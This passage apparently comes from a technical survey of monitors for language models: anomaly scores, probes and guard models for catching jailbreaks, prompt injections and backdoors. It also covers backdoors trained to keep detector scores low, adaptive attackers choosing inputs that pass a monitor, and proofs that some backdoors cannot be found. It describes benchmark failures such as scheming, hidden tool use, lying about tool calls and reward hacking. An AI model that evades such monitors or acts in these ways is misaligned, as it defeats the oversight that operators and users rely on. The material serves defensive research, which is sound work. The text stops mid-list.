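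A service with a million requests a day would get about 150,000 false alarms, far too many for blocking or human review. The service could still use LCF to select prompts for a slower automatic check.

A stricter threshold would work for some attacks. For the two text injections whose scores Min and colleagues report, D was between 16 and 38 on three models, while the thresholds were between 4.7 and 7.8, so a detector with double the threshold would still catch both. The jailbreaks on Llama-3 overlap much more with harmless prompts, so a stricter threshold would miss more of them. Setting a stricter threshold would also require more data, because with 200 prompts a 1% threshold depends only on the second-highest score.

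### At what depth do the threats appear?

Min and colleagues also examined which layers showed the largest departures for each type of input. For explicit jailbreaks and machine-optimised strings, these were the first six layers, and for softer role-play, somewhat later ones. Plainly harmful requests stood out most in the middle layers, roughly 12 to 23, and prompt injections mostly did too. Backdoors tended to appear in the late layers, where the model's output takes its final form. On Gemma, single-layer scores detected backdoors with an average AUROC of 0.52 in the first third of the network, 0.83 in the middle third and 0.96 in the last third.

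The pattern has many exceptions. In the 14 Llama-3 models, the best layer for detecting a backdoor was in the middle third for seven and in the first third for three. Text instructions inserted into coding questions caused their largest shifts in late layers in three of the four models. Min and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

An operator therefore can't pick one layer in advance. A version of LCF that read only the third-last layer left 14.2% of backdoor attacks working on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.9% for the full version. One backdoor succeeded 70% of the time against the single-layer version. But combining layers can dilute a strong signal. On the Llama-3 model where 30% of attacks got past the full version, only 0.5% got past the single-layer version.

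Min and colleagues trained backdoors to keep LCF's score low. LCF still caught most triggered prompts in most tests, but it missed most of them in the worst test.

### Misbehaviour or unusual wording?

LCF could flag a prompt because the model is about to misbehave or merely because the prompt is unlike the calibration prompts. Harmful requests without a jailbreak help separate these explanations. On Llama-3, LCF flagged 27% of them, not far above the 13% of harmless prompts it flagged, but it flagged 62% to 92% of the jailbreaks. LCF therefore seems to flag jailbreaks on that model mostly because of their wording.

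On Qwen2.5 14B, LCF flagged 92% of the plainly harmful requests. Min and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models represent harmful content more distinctly. They may be right, but the result isn't evidence that LCF detects misbehaviour, because a safety-trained model normally, and correctly, refuses such requests. A useful further test would put a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, inside the same role-play to see whether LCF reacts to the role-play itself.

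An email with an injected prompt is longer than the original, so the score might simply be detecting length. But Min and colleagues found that longer injections raised the score less, with correlations from −0.17 to −0.67 across the four models and two settings. The score therefore doesn't simply grow with length, though it might still jump whenever someone appends an unrelated paragraph. In the printed examples, each injection also begins with a label in capitals that marks it as an instruction to the assistant, which a simple text search would find. The label can't be the whole explanation, because the code injection that LCF missed on Llama-3 had it too. Adding a harmless paragraph with the same label would be a better control.

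The best evidence that LCF detects a change in behaviour comes from backdoors. LCF stopped at least 90% of the attacks that used "Current year: 2024" on every model, even though that wording is ordinary. The two excluded models are an accidental control, because they misbehaved with or without a trigger. Their triggered prompts contained the same kinds of trigger words as the other models' prompts, but even the best single layer had an AUROC of only 0.67 on both. The trigger words alone therefore didn't cause a large anomaly, which suggests that LCF detected the switch from good to bad behaviour on the other models.

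However, a model can misbehave without raising an alarm. Min and colleagues tested whether LCF could predict which of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions a model would answer wrongly. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58 on three models, close to chance. Nothing in the prompt marks these questions as unusual, and the mistake may only arise as the model writes its answer.

### A detector trained on labelled attacks

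*LLMScan* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2024) is a supervised alternative that interferes with the model and measures the effect. It replaces each token of the prompt with a dash, one at a time, and records how much the model's attention changes. It also skips each layer in turn and records how much the score of the first output token changes. It summarises the token effects in five statistics and keeps one number for each layer. Two small neural networks, trained on labelled examples, then use these values to classify the model's behaviour as normal or bad.

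On the jailbreaks from the table, LLMScan had an AUROC of 0.99 or more on every model, while LCF ranged from 0.86 to 1.00. The difference was largest on harmful requests without a jailbreak, where LLMScan scored 0.99 on Llama-3 and LCF only 0.65. The model's internal computations therefore differ between those requests and harmless ones, but LCF's score captures little of the difference. Averaged over the three jailbreaks and the harmful requests without one, LLMScan's AUROC was higher by 0.16 on Llama-3, 0.09 on Qwen2.5 7B, 0.06 on Gemma and 0.03 on Qwen2.5 14B.

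This comparison favours LLMScan, which was trained on 70% of the examples of each attack and tested on the remaining 30%, whereas LCF was trained on none. In a fairer test, Min and colleagues trained classifiers on LCF's layer scores, using labelled examples of every backdoor type except the one they tested. With the best classifier, 5.6% of attacks on Llama-3 still worked, compared with 9.4% with LCF. Labels therefore helped modestly, even against an unfamiliar type of backdoor.

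A classifier could also score well on LLMScan's lie-detection tests by detecting the instruction to lie. To produce lies, Zhang and colleagues added an instruction such as "Answer the following question with a lie", which the truthful examples lacked. In the jailbreak tests, the prompts labelled as normal were harmful requests without a jailbreak, so the results don't show how often LLMScan would flag everyday questions.

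Like functional attribution, LLMScan has to run the model many times. Zhang and colleagues measured scan times of 3.3 to 7.7 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip for prompts averaging 30 tokens, about as long as the models took to write their answers. At the reported 0.04 seconds per token and 0.08 seconds per layer, scanning a 500-token email would take more than 20 seconds on a 32-layer model. LCF uses activations the model computes anyway and slows the model by less than 0.1%.

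### Directions taken from the weights

LCF treats every number in a layer alike, although a backdoor may affect only a few directions. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for those directions in the changes that fine-tuning made to the model:

1. Subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. In each layer, do this for the two matrices that write into the residual stream.
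2. Split each difference into a sum of simple parts, using a standard method called singular value decomposition: ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.
3. Keep the directions uᵢ of the 20 largest parts of each matrix, which gives 40 directions per layer.
4. Run ordinary chats through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations.
5. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges.

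In step 2, one part of the change responds to the input pattern vᵢ and adds the direction uᵢ to the activations with strength σᵢ. Suppose σᵢ is 5. If an ordinary token's activations a give vᵢ · a = 0.01, this part adds only 0.05uᵢ. If a trigger's activations give 0.6, it adds 3uᵢ, which may push the activations outside their usual range.

The directions come from the weights alone, so the operator needs neither the fine-tuning data nor examples of the trigger. But the method needs the original model's weights, and the ranges came from about 50,000 ordinary chats. The large number of chats keeps false alarms down. If all the chats come from the same source, a new chat has a 2/n chance of falling outside the range of the n − 1 earlier chats on any given direction. With 1,000 directions and 50,000 chats, the false-positive rate is at most about 4%.

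Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's answer, with false-positive rates below 1%. These rates aren't directly comparable with LCF's, because the models and backdoors differed. Still, a 0.5% rate would mean 5,000 false alarms per million requests, compared with 150,000 at a 15% rate.

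In the ninth set-up, where any one of three words could trigger the backdoor, the monitor flagged only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that two of the words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration chats and widened the normal ranges. With three invented words instead, detection before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%, but detection by the end of the answer rose only to 70%, so the use of common words as triggers explains at most part of the problem.

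The published procedure also widens a range whenever an input falls outside it, so the detection rates apply to the first use of a trigger. A second use might pass as normal. An operator could prevent this by updating the ranges only after someone has reviewed the flagged input.

The same method can detect questions about subjects that a model's developers have trained it to forget. It flagged 91% of such conversations for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, but only 36% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking. Jailbreaks and prompt injections don't change the weights, so the weight difference contains no sign of them, and an operator would need another monitor to catch them.

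## Does anomaly detection add anything to trained safety classifiers?

Using labelled attacks improved detection in most comparisons so far. A company that runs a chatbot usually has such labels, so it will probably run a trained classifier anyway, either a guard model that reads text or a probe that reads activations. An anomaly score is then useful only if it catches harm that the classifier misses, without adding too many false alarms.

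### An early test at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to recognise harmful requests without training on any. Anthropic had collected one set of conversations in which people wanted ordinary help and another in which they tried to provoke harmful replies. Bai and colleagues fitted a mean and a covariance matrix to a model's activations on the helpful set, then scored unseen prompts from both sets with

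score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (x − μ)

The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the second is the same distance with every correlation set to zero. The score therefore measures only what the correlations add, so it detects points that break the usual correlations but can miss extreme values that follow them. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, −1) scores 20 − 2 = 18 and (1, 1) scores about 1 − 2 = −1. The point (3, 3) scores −8.5, although it lies three standard deviations out on both axes, because it follows the usual correlation.

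Without any harmful prompts as examples, the best AUROC was about 0.85, from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. When Bai and colleagues gave the detector ten harmful prompts, the AUROC rose to 0.94. With ten harmful prompts, a model with only 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as the model 4,000 times larger reached without them. Bai and colleagues still saw an advantage in using no harmful prompts, because that detector could also reject harmless off-topic requests, such as a cookery question to a coding assistant.

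*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) later tested the relative Mahalanobis distance, which had inspired Anthropic's formula, and found that it performed poorly. Its AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.65 on six collections of toxic text, and between 0.36 and 0.48 on six collections of harmful requests, which is worse than guessing. However, the embeddings came from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues had found that detection improved with model size.

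### Why trained monitors need help

A trained classifier scores every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, and you can't tell from the score alone whether it is a guess. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how much this matters in practice. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe reuses numbers the model already computes, so it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each prompt.

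They trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on several kinds of unfamiliar data. Some tests used long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code. Some of these prompts had a harmful request at the start, at the end or before the last block of code. Other tests used known jailbreaks and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The harmless prompts included questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

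| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Story rewrites missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% | 0% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 9% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% | 1.2% |
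| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 9% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its scores over all tokens. If a harmful request takes up 50 of 900,000 tokens, it gets only 0.006% of the weight in that average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the harmful tokens still had too little influence among so many others.

Taking the highest score instead of an average solves that problem but causes false alarms, since a harmless prompt with 900,000 tokens has 900,000 chances to produce one high score. One such probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues settled on averaging scores within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive.

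Their other remedy combined the probe with a language model. The probe classifies the prompts it scores very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. With Flash checking about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error overlap. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

None of these remedies uses an anomaly score. Such a score would probably have helped little with the long prompts, because the harmful and harmless ones were equally long and contained the same kind of code. The study shows that trained monitors fail on unfamiliar data, but it does not show that measuring unfamiliarity fixes the problem.

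### A benchmark of unfamiliar failures

Testing whether anomaly detection adds anything to a guard model requires failures that the guard model has never seen. Published guard models are trained on huge safety datasets, so nobody outside the company that trained them can be sure what is new to them. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They took the prompts from Anthropic's public data, had a language model write replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had another model judge the results.

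Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has seven test sets of failures that the training set leaves out:

- Jailbreaks, where the assistant gives in to a prompt designed to get around its restrictions.
- Missing tools, where the assistant pretends that a tool exists, or that a failed call to one succeeded.
- Hidden tool use, where it conceals an action such as sending a user's data to someone else.
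- Insecure code, where it answers a programming question with code that contains a vulnerability.
- Scheming, where its written reasoning mentions that it may be under evaluation and it plans for a harmful long-term outcome.
- Extreme sycophancy, where it praises or confirms whatever the user believes.
- Controlling behaviour, where it tries to direct the user's life.

The first four contain prompts unlike those in training, while in the other three only the replies are unusual. A language model checked samples of the training data for each failure. It usually flagged less than 1% of them, and most of those flags were mistakes.

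Feng and colleagues added two anomaly scores to the guard model. One is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-token activations from those of safe training conversations. The other is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. They trained this second model on safe conversations only, so unfamiliar ones should have a higher perplexity. The combined score is

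S = S_guard + λ S_anomaly

where λ is the largest weight that doesn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. Choosing λ this way needs no examples of the seven new failures. All monitors used a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

### How large is the gain?

The table gives detection rates with Gemma 2 9B as the underlying model.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
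|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

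Adding both scores raises average detection of the new failures by about eight percentage points, but the monitor still misses 61% of them. More than two fifths of the gain comes from jailbreaks, and almost none comes from the three sets on tools and code. Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% without the scores and 45.7% with them, because they also include familiar unsafe conversations, of which every version catches about 91%.

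Those three results are disappointing because Feng and colleagues illustrate their idea with an assistant that lies about a failed tool call, and no combination caught more than 3% of the set containing such lies. Perplexity averages over the whole conversation, so a short lie has little effect on it. If a model gives 195 tokens a probability of 0.5 and five tokens a probability of 0.001, those five raise the perplexity only from 2 to 2.3. If all 200 tokens are slightly odd, with a probability of 0.3, the perplexity is 3.3. Perplexity helps more with flattery because flattery runs through a whole reply.

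The gain is also small in that adding both anomaly scores helps about as much as letting the guard model raise twice as many false alarms. Feng and colleagues report that the guard model alone averages 44.1% with a threshold that flags 2% of safe conversations, close to the 45.7% it averages with both scores at 1%. At a stricter threshold of 0.5%, adding both scores raises the average by only 1.8 points. Such small differences mean little, because the paper's figures for the 1% threshold differ by up to 1.7 points between two of its tables.

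Using both anomaly scores together added between 5 and 8 points on five of the six models tested. On the largest Gemma model they added only 0.4 points, which Feng and colleagues suspect is due to poor training settings. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both scores reached 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a model with 32 billion parameters and neither score. This is the best argument for adding the scores when a company can't afford a large guard model.

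### Are more labels a better remedy?

The Mahalanobis score in MOOD depends on labels, because it uses activations from a guard model trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations. When Feng and colleagues computed the score from the original Gemma model instead, it raised the average by at most 1.2 points, compared with 6 points for the guard model's activations. This fits the earlier finding that feature quality matters more than the choice of score.

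They also tested whether training a guard model on a wider range of labelled failures would help it recognise new ones. For each test set, they added the other six to the training data. With Gemma 2 2B, this raised detection of scheming from 14% to 70%, while the two anomaly scores together raised it only to 18%. Detection of hidden tool use rose from 0% to 23% with the extra training data but stayed at 0% with the anomaly scores. Both approaches detected 44% of jailbreaks, and the anomaly scores detected slightly more sycophancy, at 47% compared with 43%.

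Some of the improvement from labels comes from overlap between the test sets, since the two about tools are similar. Feng and colleagues tried to separate this effect by counting the failures caught by any of six guard models, each trained with one additional set. Together, these models caught 36% of the scheming conversations, so training on all six sets at once helped with scheming. It didn't help consistently elsewhere, and Feng and colleagues advise against relying on varied training data alone. An operator can use both approaches, but based on these figures, collecting more kinds of labelled failures seems the better first step.

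### False alarms on harmless novelty

Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added.

Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference data reduced the second figure to 7.6% without lowering detection of the seven failures. This fix is easy once the operator notices that the reference data lacks a language, but the next unfamiliar language may cause the same trouble. The guard model would probably also have to catch harmful Swahili conversations largely by itself after the change. Perplexity seems better for a service with varied users, since it provides over half the gain with about a ninth of the false alarms on Swahili.

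### Modelling only acceptable prompts

Ganguly and colleagues go further and propose detecting harm with no harmful examples at all. Their detector, T3, works as follows:

1. It embeds about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections of instructions, using three embedding models.
2. Around each safe prompt, it draws a ball that reaches that prompt's k-th nearest safe neighbour. For a new prompt, it records whether any ball contains it and how many do. An ordinary prompt falls inside about k balls on average.
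3. Around the new prompt, it draws a ball that reaches the k-th nearest of the other new prompts. It records whether this ball contains any safe prompts, and what share of them.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give four numbers for each embedding model, or twelve in total. T3 fits a one-class support vector machine, or a mixture of bell curves, to the twelve numbers for safe prompts and uses it to score new ones.

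Step 3 makes the score depend on which prompts arrive together, as in the batch tests described earlier. Hateful tweets lie close to one another, so when they fill a batch, the ball around each one is small and contains few safe prompts. A single hateful tweet among ordinary requests would have a larger ball and might look more normal.

The table gives the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful items. The last column shows whichever trained classifier or commercial moderation service did best on each set. This favors the classifiers and services in the comparison, because the best one differs from set to set.

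| Test set | T3 (support vector version) | Best trained rival |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 17% | 14% |
| Davidson | 4% | 11% |
| HASOC | 19% | 41% |
| HatEval | 4% | 26% |
| OffensEval | 2% | 52% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 17% | 51% |
| AdvBench | 17% | 67% |
| BeaverTails | 88% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 59% | 36% |
| JailbreakBench | 45% | 67% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 68% | 78% |
| XSTest | 88% | 74% |

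The first six sets contain toxic or hateful text, and T3 performs best on five of them, often by a wide margin. On the other six, which contain harmful requests and jailbreaks, it performs best on three. Its lowest false-positive rate on those six is 17%, which is still too high for blocking requests automatically.

Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 reduces false positives by up to 40 times. Their leading example compares T3's false-positive rate of 2.0% on OffensEval with 75.2% for a guard model called DuoGuard. Google's Perspective service had a rate of 51.7% on the same data, so T3's reduction relative to Perspective is about 26-fold. Several guard models in the study have a false-positive rate of 100% only because they answer just "safe" or "unsafe". If such a model catches fewer than 95% of harmful items, the only threshold that reaches 95% is one that flags everything.

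### Harm, or topic and style?

In these tests, the safe items came from T3's own collections of instructions, while the harmful items came from each benchmark. Many of the hateful texts are social media posts, so a detector that only distinguished posts from instructions would score very well without recognising hate. A fair test would include harmless posts, such as complaints about a late train.

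The results in other languages have the same weakness. T3 learned from English prompts, and its AUROC on toxic prompts in 14 languages stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. A detector that flagged everything in Japanese would also do well on toxic Japanese prompts, so the test needs harmless Japanese prompts before it can support Ganguly and colleagues' conclusion that harmful content has the same geometric signature in every language. The Swahili result in MOOD shows that this concern is realistic, though T3's multilingual embedding models may make the problem less severe.

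The difference between the two halves of the table also suggests that style matters. The six sets of harmful requests are mostly phrased like the safe instructions, and the false-positive rate is between 45% and 88% on all of them except AdvBench.

When Ganguly and colleagues took safe and harmful texts from the same source, every method they tried, trained or not, did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5. They used pairs of replies from Anthropic's data, treating the preferred reply as safe and the rejected one as harmful. They attribute this result to the data, because the preferred replies also contain profanity and the two replies in a pair are nearly identical. That is a fair objection, so this test can't show how T3 would do on matched texts that clearly differ in harm.

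Two results count in T3's favour. On OR-Bench, which measures how often a monitor rejects harmless prompts that look risky, T3's false-positive rate was 22% to 25%, compared with 15% for Llama Guard 3 and 44% for DuoGuard. T3 also had an AUROC of 0.98 on a jailbreak that rewords harmful requests as a student's questions. Since those questions are meant to look innocent, this suggests T3 detects more than rude language. A further control would be to test T3 on harmless chemistry questions in the same student's voice, because the rewording may itself have a recognisable style.

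### Cheap scores first, people last

An anomaly score is a poor reason to block a request, since unusual requests are mostly harmless, but it can be a good reason to look more closely. That suggests three stages:

1. Software computes a trained score and an anomaly score for every request. If the classifier is confident and the request is familiar, the software follows the classifier.
2. If the classifier is unsure or the request is unusual, a language model examines the full text.
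3. A person reviews what the language model flags.

Google's combination of a probe and Gemini runs Gemini only when the probe's output is uncertain, so it can't correct the probe's confident errors, which are the kind to expect on unfamiliar data. An anomaly score could send some of those cases to Gemini. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard model with an anomaly check. It measures an input's Mahalanobis distance to the average safe example and to the average unsafe one, and flags the input as unfamiliar if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 35, an input at a distance of 40 from the average safe example and 45 from the average unsafe one is closer to the safe examples, but too far from both for the classification to be reliable.

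The rates from MOOD can be used to estimate the drawbacks of such a system. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 attacks of kinds absent from the guard model's training data. Of the harmless requests, 20,000 are as unfamiliar as the Swahili conversations.

| First stage | Attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 31 | 9,800 |
| Guard model and perplexity | 36 | 11,980 |
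| Guard model, perplexity and Mahalanobis | 39 | 29,360 |

Perplexity catches five more attacks but requires about 440 additional checks for each. Adding both scores catches eight more than the guard model alone and requires about 2,400 checks for each. If people did all the checking at two minutes per request, the checks in the last row would take almost 1,000 hours.

The second stage reduces this greatly, but the size of the reduction depends on the kind of requests it receives. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. At a rate of 0.3%, 88 of the 29,360 requests would reach a person, who would need about three hours to review them. At 14%, more than 4,100 requests would need review, which would take about 138 hours. The language model would also dismiss some real attacks, and neither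 later stage can catch the 61 attacks that the first stage let through.

Reviewers' decisions can improve both scores. Requests they judge harmless go into the reference set, as with the 20 Swahili conversations, and those they judge harmful become labelled examples for the classifier.

### Monitors that look for named behaviours

Most of the activation monitors on offer in 2026 look for behaviours chosen in advance, rather than for anomalies. Goodfire, an interpretability company, sells a platform for examining and changing models that can also monitor them while they run. One published application uses probes to find hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Goodfire reports that a training method based on this work reduced hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B by 58% when the probes also ran alongside the model, and that each intervention cost about a ninetieth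 as much as it would with a language model as judge. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, look for signs that a model is exploiting flaws in how its work is scored.

GAVEL, which Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, released as open-source software, looks for combinations of behaviours. They trained a small network to recognise 23 "cognitive elements" in a model's activations, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing payment tools. An operator then writes rules that combine them. The rule for phishing is

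create content AND (tell someone to click OR ask someone to provide something OR personal information)

An operator can change a rule without retraining the network. Each alarm also shows which elements caused it, which is more informative than a distance of 31 from an average. Computing the elements slows the model by less than 1%.

On nine kinds of misuse, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 and flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations on closely related subjects. A language model wrote all of these conversations. On everyday chats from a public collection, GAVEL's false-positive rate was 8.8%. Its rules may partly explain the higher rate, since a request for a newsletter with a sign-up link also satisfies the phishing rule.

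Rozenfeld and colleagues also provide a tool that generates new elements, rules and training examples from a written description of a violation, so GAVEL can be quickly extended to a new kind of misuse once someone has thought of it. Until then, GAVEL has no rule that would catch the misuse, even if the model's activations are very unusual.

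## What can such monitoring promise against inputs chosen to escape it?

Suppose an operator tests a monitor on 100 versions of a jailbreak, and it flags 95 of them. Someone who copies one of the 100 from a web forum, unaware of the monitor, has a 5% chance of getting through. But an attacker with a copy of the monitor can check all 100 and send one of the five that pass, which reduces the detection rate from 95% to zero with the same monitor and the same jailbreaks.

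Unfamiliar inputs can reach a monitor from three sources:

- Accidental shift, when nobody intends harm, as when customers start writing in a new language.
- An attacker who ignores the monitor and looks only for inputs that cause harm.
- An adaptive attacker, who knows about the monitor and looks for inputs that cause harm and also score as normal.

Tests on accidental shift or a fixed set of attacks measure a monitor's average performance on inputs collected without that monitor in mind. An adaptive attacker needs only one harmful input that scores as normal, and average performance is weak evidence of whether one exists. Most of the detection rates in earlier sections are averages of this kind.

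Detectors can fail even against attackers who ignore them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten methods for detecting manipulated images and found that many failed in this way. Researchers have also found inputs that cause harm while a model's activations look normal, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues note.

Guaranteeing that a monitor will withstand every attack requires a proof, because an experiment can only show that a particular attack fails. Most proofs so far establish limits on what a monitor can do.

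### Learning from normal data alone

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended a 2022 conference paper on when OOD detection can be learned. They call it learnable if some algorithm trained only on normal examples approaches the lowest achievable error rate as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must converge at a guaranteed rate for every pair of normal and abnormal sources under consideration.

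Learning the best detection rule from normal examples alone is impossible in general, because normal traffic and attacks can overlap. Suppose one kind of message makes up 10% of normal traffic and 50% of attacks. If attacks are 1% of all traffic, then 9.9% of all traffic is normal messages of this kind and 0.5% is attacks of this kind, so the best rule lets them through. If attacks are half of all traffic, those shares become 5% and 25%, and the best rule flags them. The normal examples look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which rule to use.

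Learning can fail even when no item could come from both sources. Fang and colleagues prove this, under mild conditions, for detectors chosen from a set of rules with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. A straight line across a sheet of paper can split three points in every way but never four, so the VC dimension of straight lines is three. In ordinary classification, where the training data includes examples of every class, a finite VC dimension guarantees learnability.

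*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the result by showing that learning is still impossible when any rule is allowed and no guaranteed speed of learning is required. A finite set of normal examples is compatible with infinitely many pairs of sources. A useful detector has to accept normal items it has never seen, so it must accept items that fall in the gaps between its examples. Without further assumptions, the harmful items could lie in those gaps.

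Further assumptions make learning possible again. If the operator knows that every harmful item lies more than a distance τ from every normal one, the detector can accept any new item within τ of a reference item and flag the rest, which is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. This detector never accepts a harmful item, and its false alarms become rarer as the reference set grows. If normal data also lie within a region of known size, the number of examples the detector needs has a limit, though it can be impractically high. If normal data could fill all 768 dimensions of an embedding, halving τ would multiply that limit by roughly 2⁷⁶⁸. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for sources that don't overlap if the density of either one changes smoothly from place to place.

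These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that detectors fail on real data. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between normal and abnormal items. When shift is accidental, an operator can check whether the gap exists. But an adaptive attacker can influence where the harmful items lie and try to place them where there is no gap. The forged refund notice, for example, has an embedding very close to the real one's.

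### Is detecting a manipulated input easier than resisting it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, such as a photo of a dog with small pixel changes that make a network label it "cat". Building classifiers that resist such changes has been very hard, so many researchers tried to detect the altered inputs instead. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is not much easier.

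Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier that may refuse to answer. It is robust at distance ε if it classifies the original photo correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either answers correctly or refuses. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it answers, give that answer.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and give the answer for that one.

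Suppose an attacker has moved a photo by at most ε/2. The search will find an input that the detector accepts, because the original photo is within range and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered photo and therefore within ε of the original. The detector never gives a wrong answer at that distance, so its answer for that input is correct.

Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender writes each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in each group of three but can correct only one.

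The search would take far too long to run, so the theorem doesn't produce a practical classifier. But the search needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited more by a shortage of data than of computing power. A claim of robust detection therefore deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built the classifier it implies. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known.

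One of the 12 was the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues. Its reported results were for attacks that could change each pixel by up to 20 of 255 brightness levels. They implied that a classifier exists with at least 81% accuracy against changes of up to 10 levels, when the best known classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 papers reported tests against fixed attacks only, but presented the results as if they covered all attacks. Another paper's tests allowed changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have turned a 3 into an 8.

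The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε, so progress on either task helps the other. Defences with mathematically proven robustness fit this pattern. On small photos, the best such detector reached 37% against changes of up to 8 levels, and the best such classifier reached 39% against changes of up to 4.

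The theorem also depends on a limit to how far the attacker can move an input. A jailbreak can reword a request completely, so its author isn't restricted to small changes. For monitors of language models, the result is mainly useful as a caution when interpreting detection rates.

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

A bank might hire a company to train the model that approves its loans. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show that the company could keep a secret key for changing any application slightly so that the model approves it. They prove two versions of this result.

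One version works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A mechanism inside the model checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature, and changes the answer if they do. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who inspects the model's weights might still notice the mechanism.

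The other version hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and never trained. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure but draws those weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient test for the pattern would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. The proof covers every efficient test, including anomaly scores not yet invented.

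Several defences remain possible:

- The proof concerns someone who inspects the model without seeing a triggered input. A monitor that sees the trigger arrive has more information.
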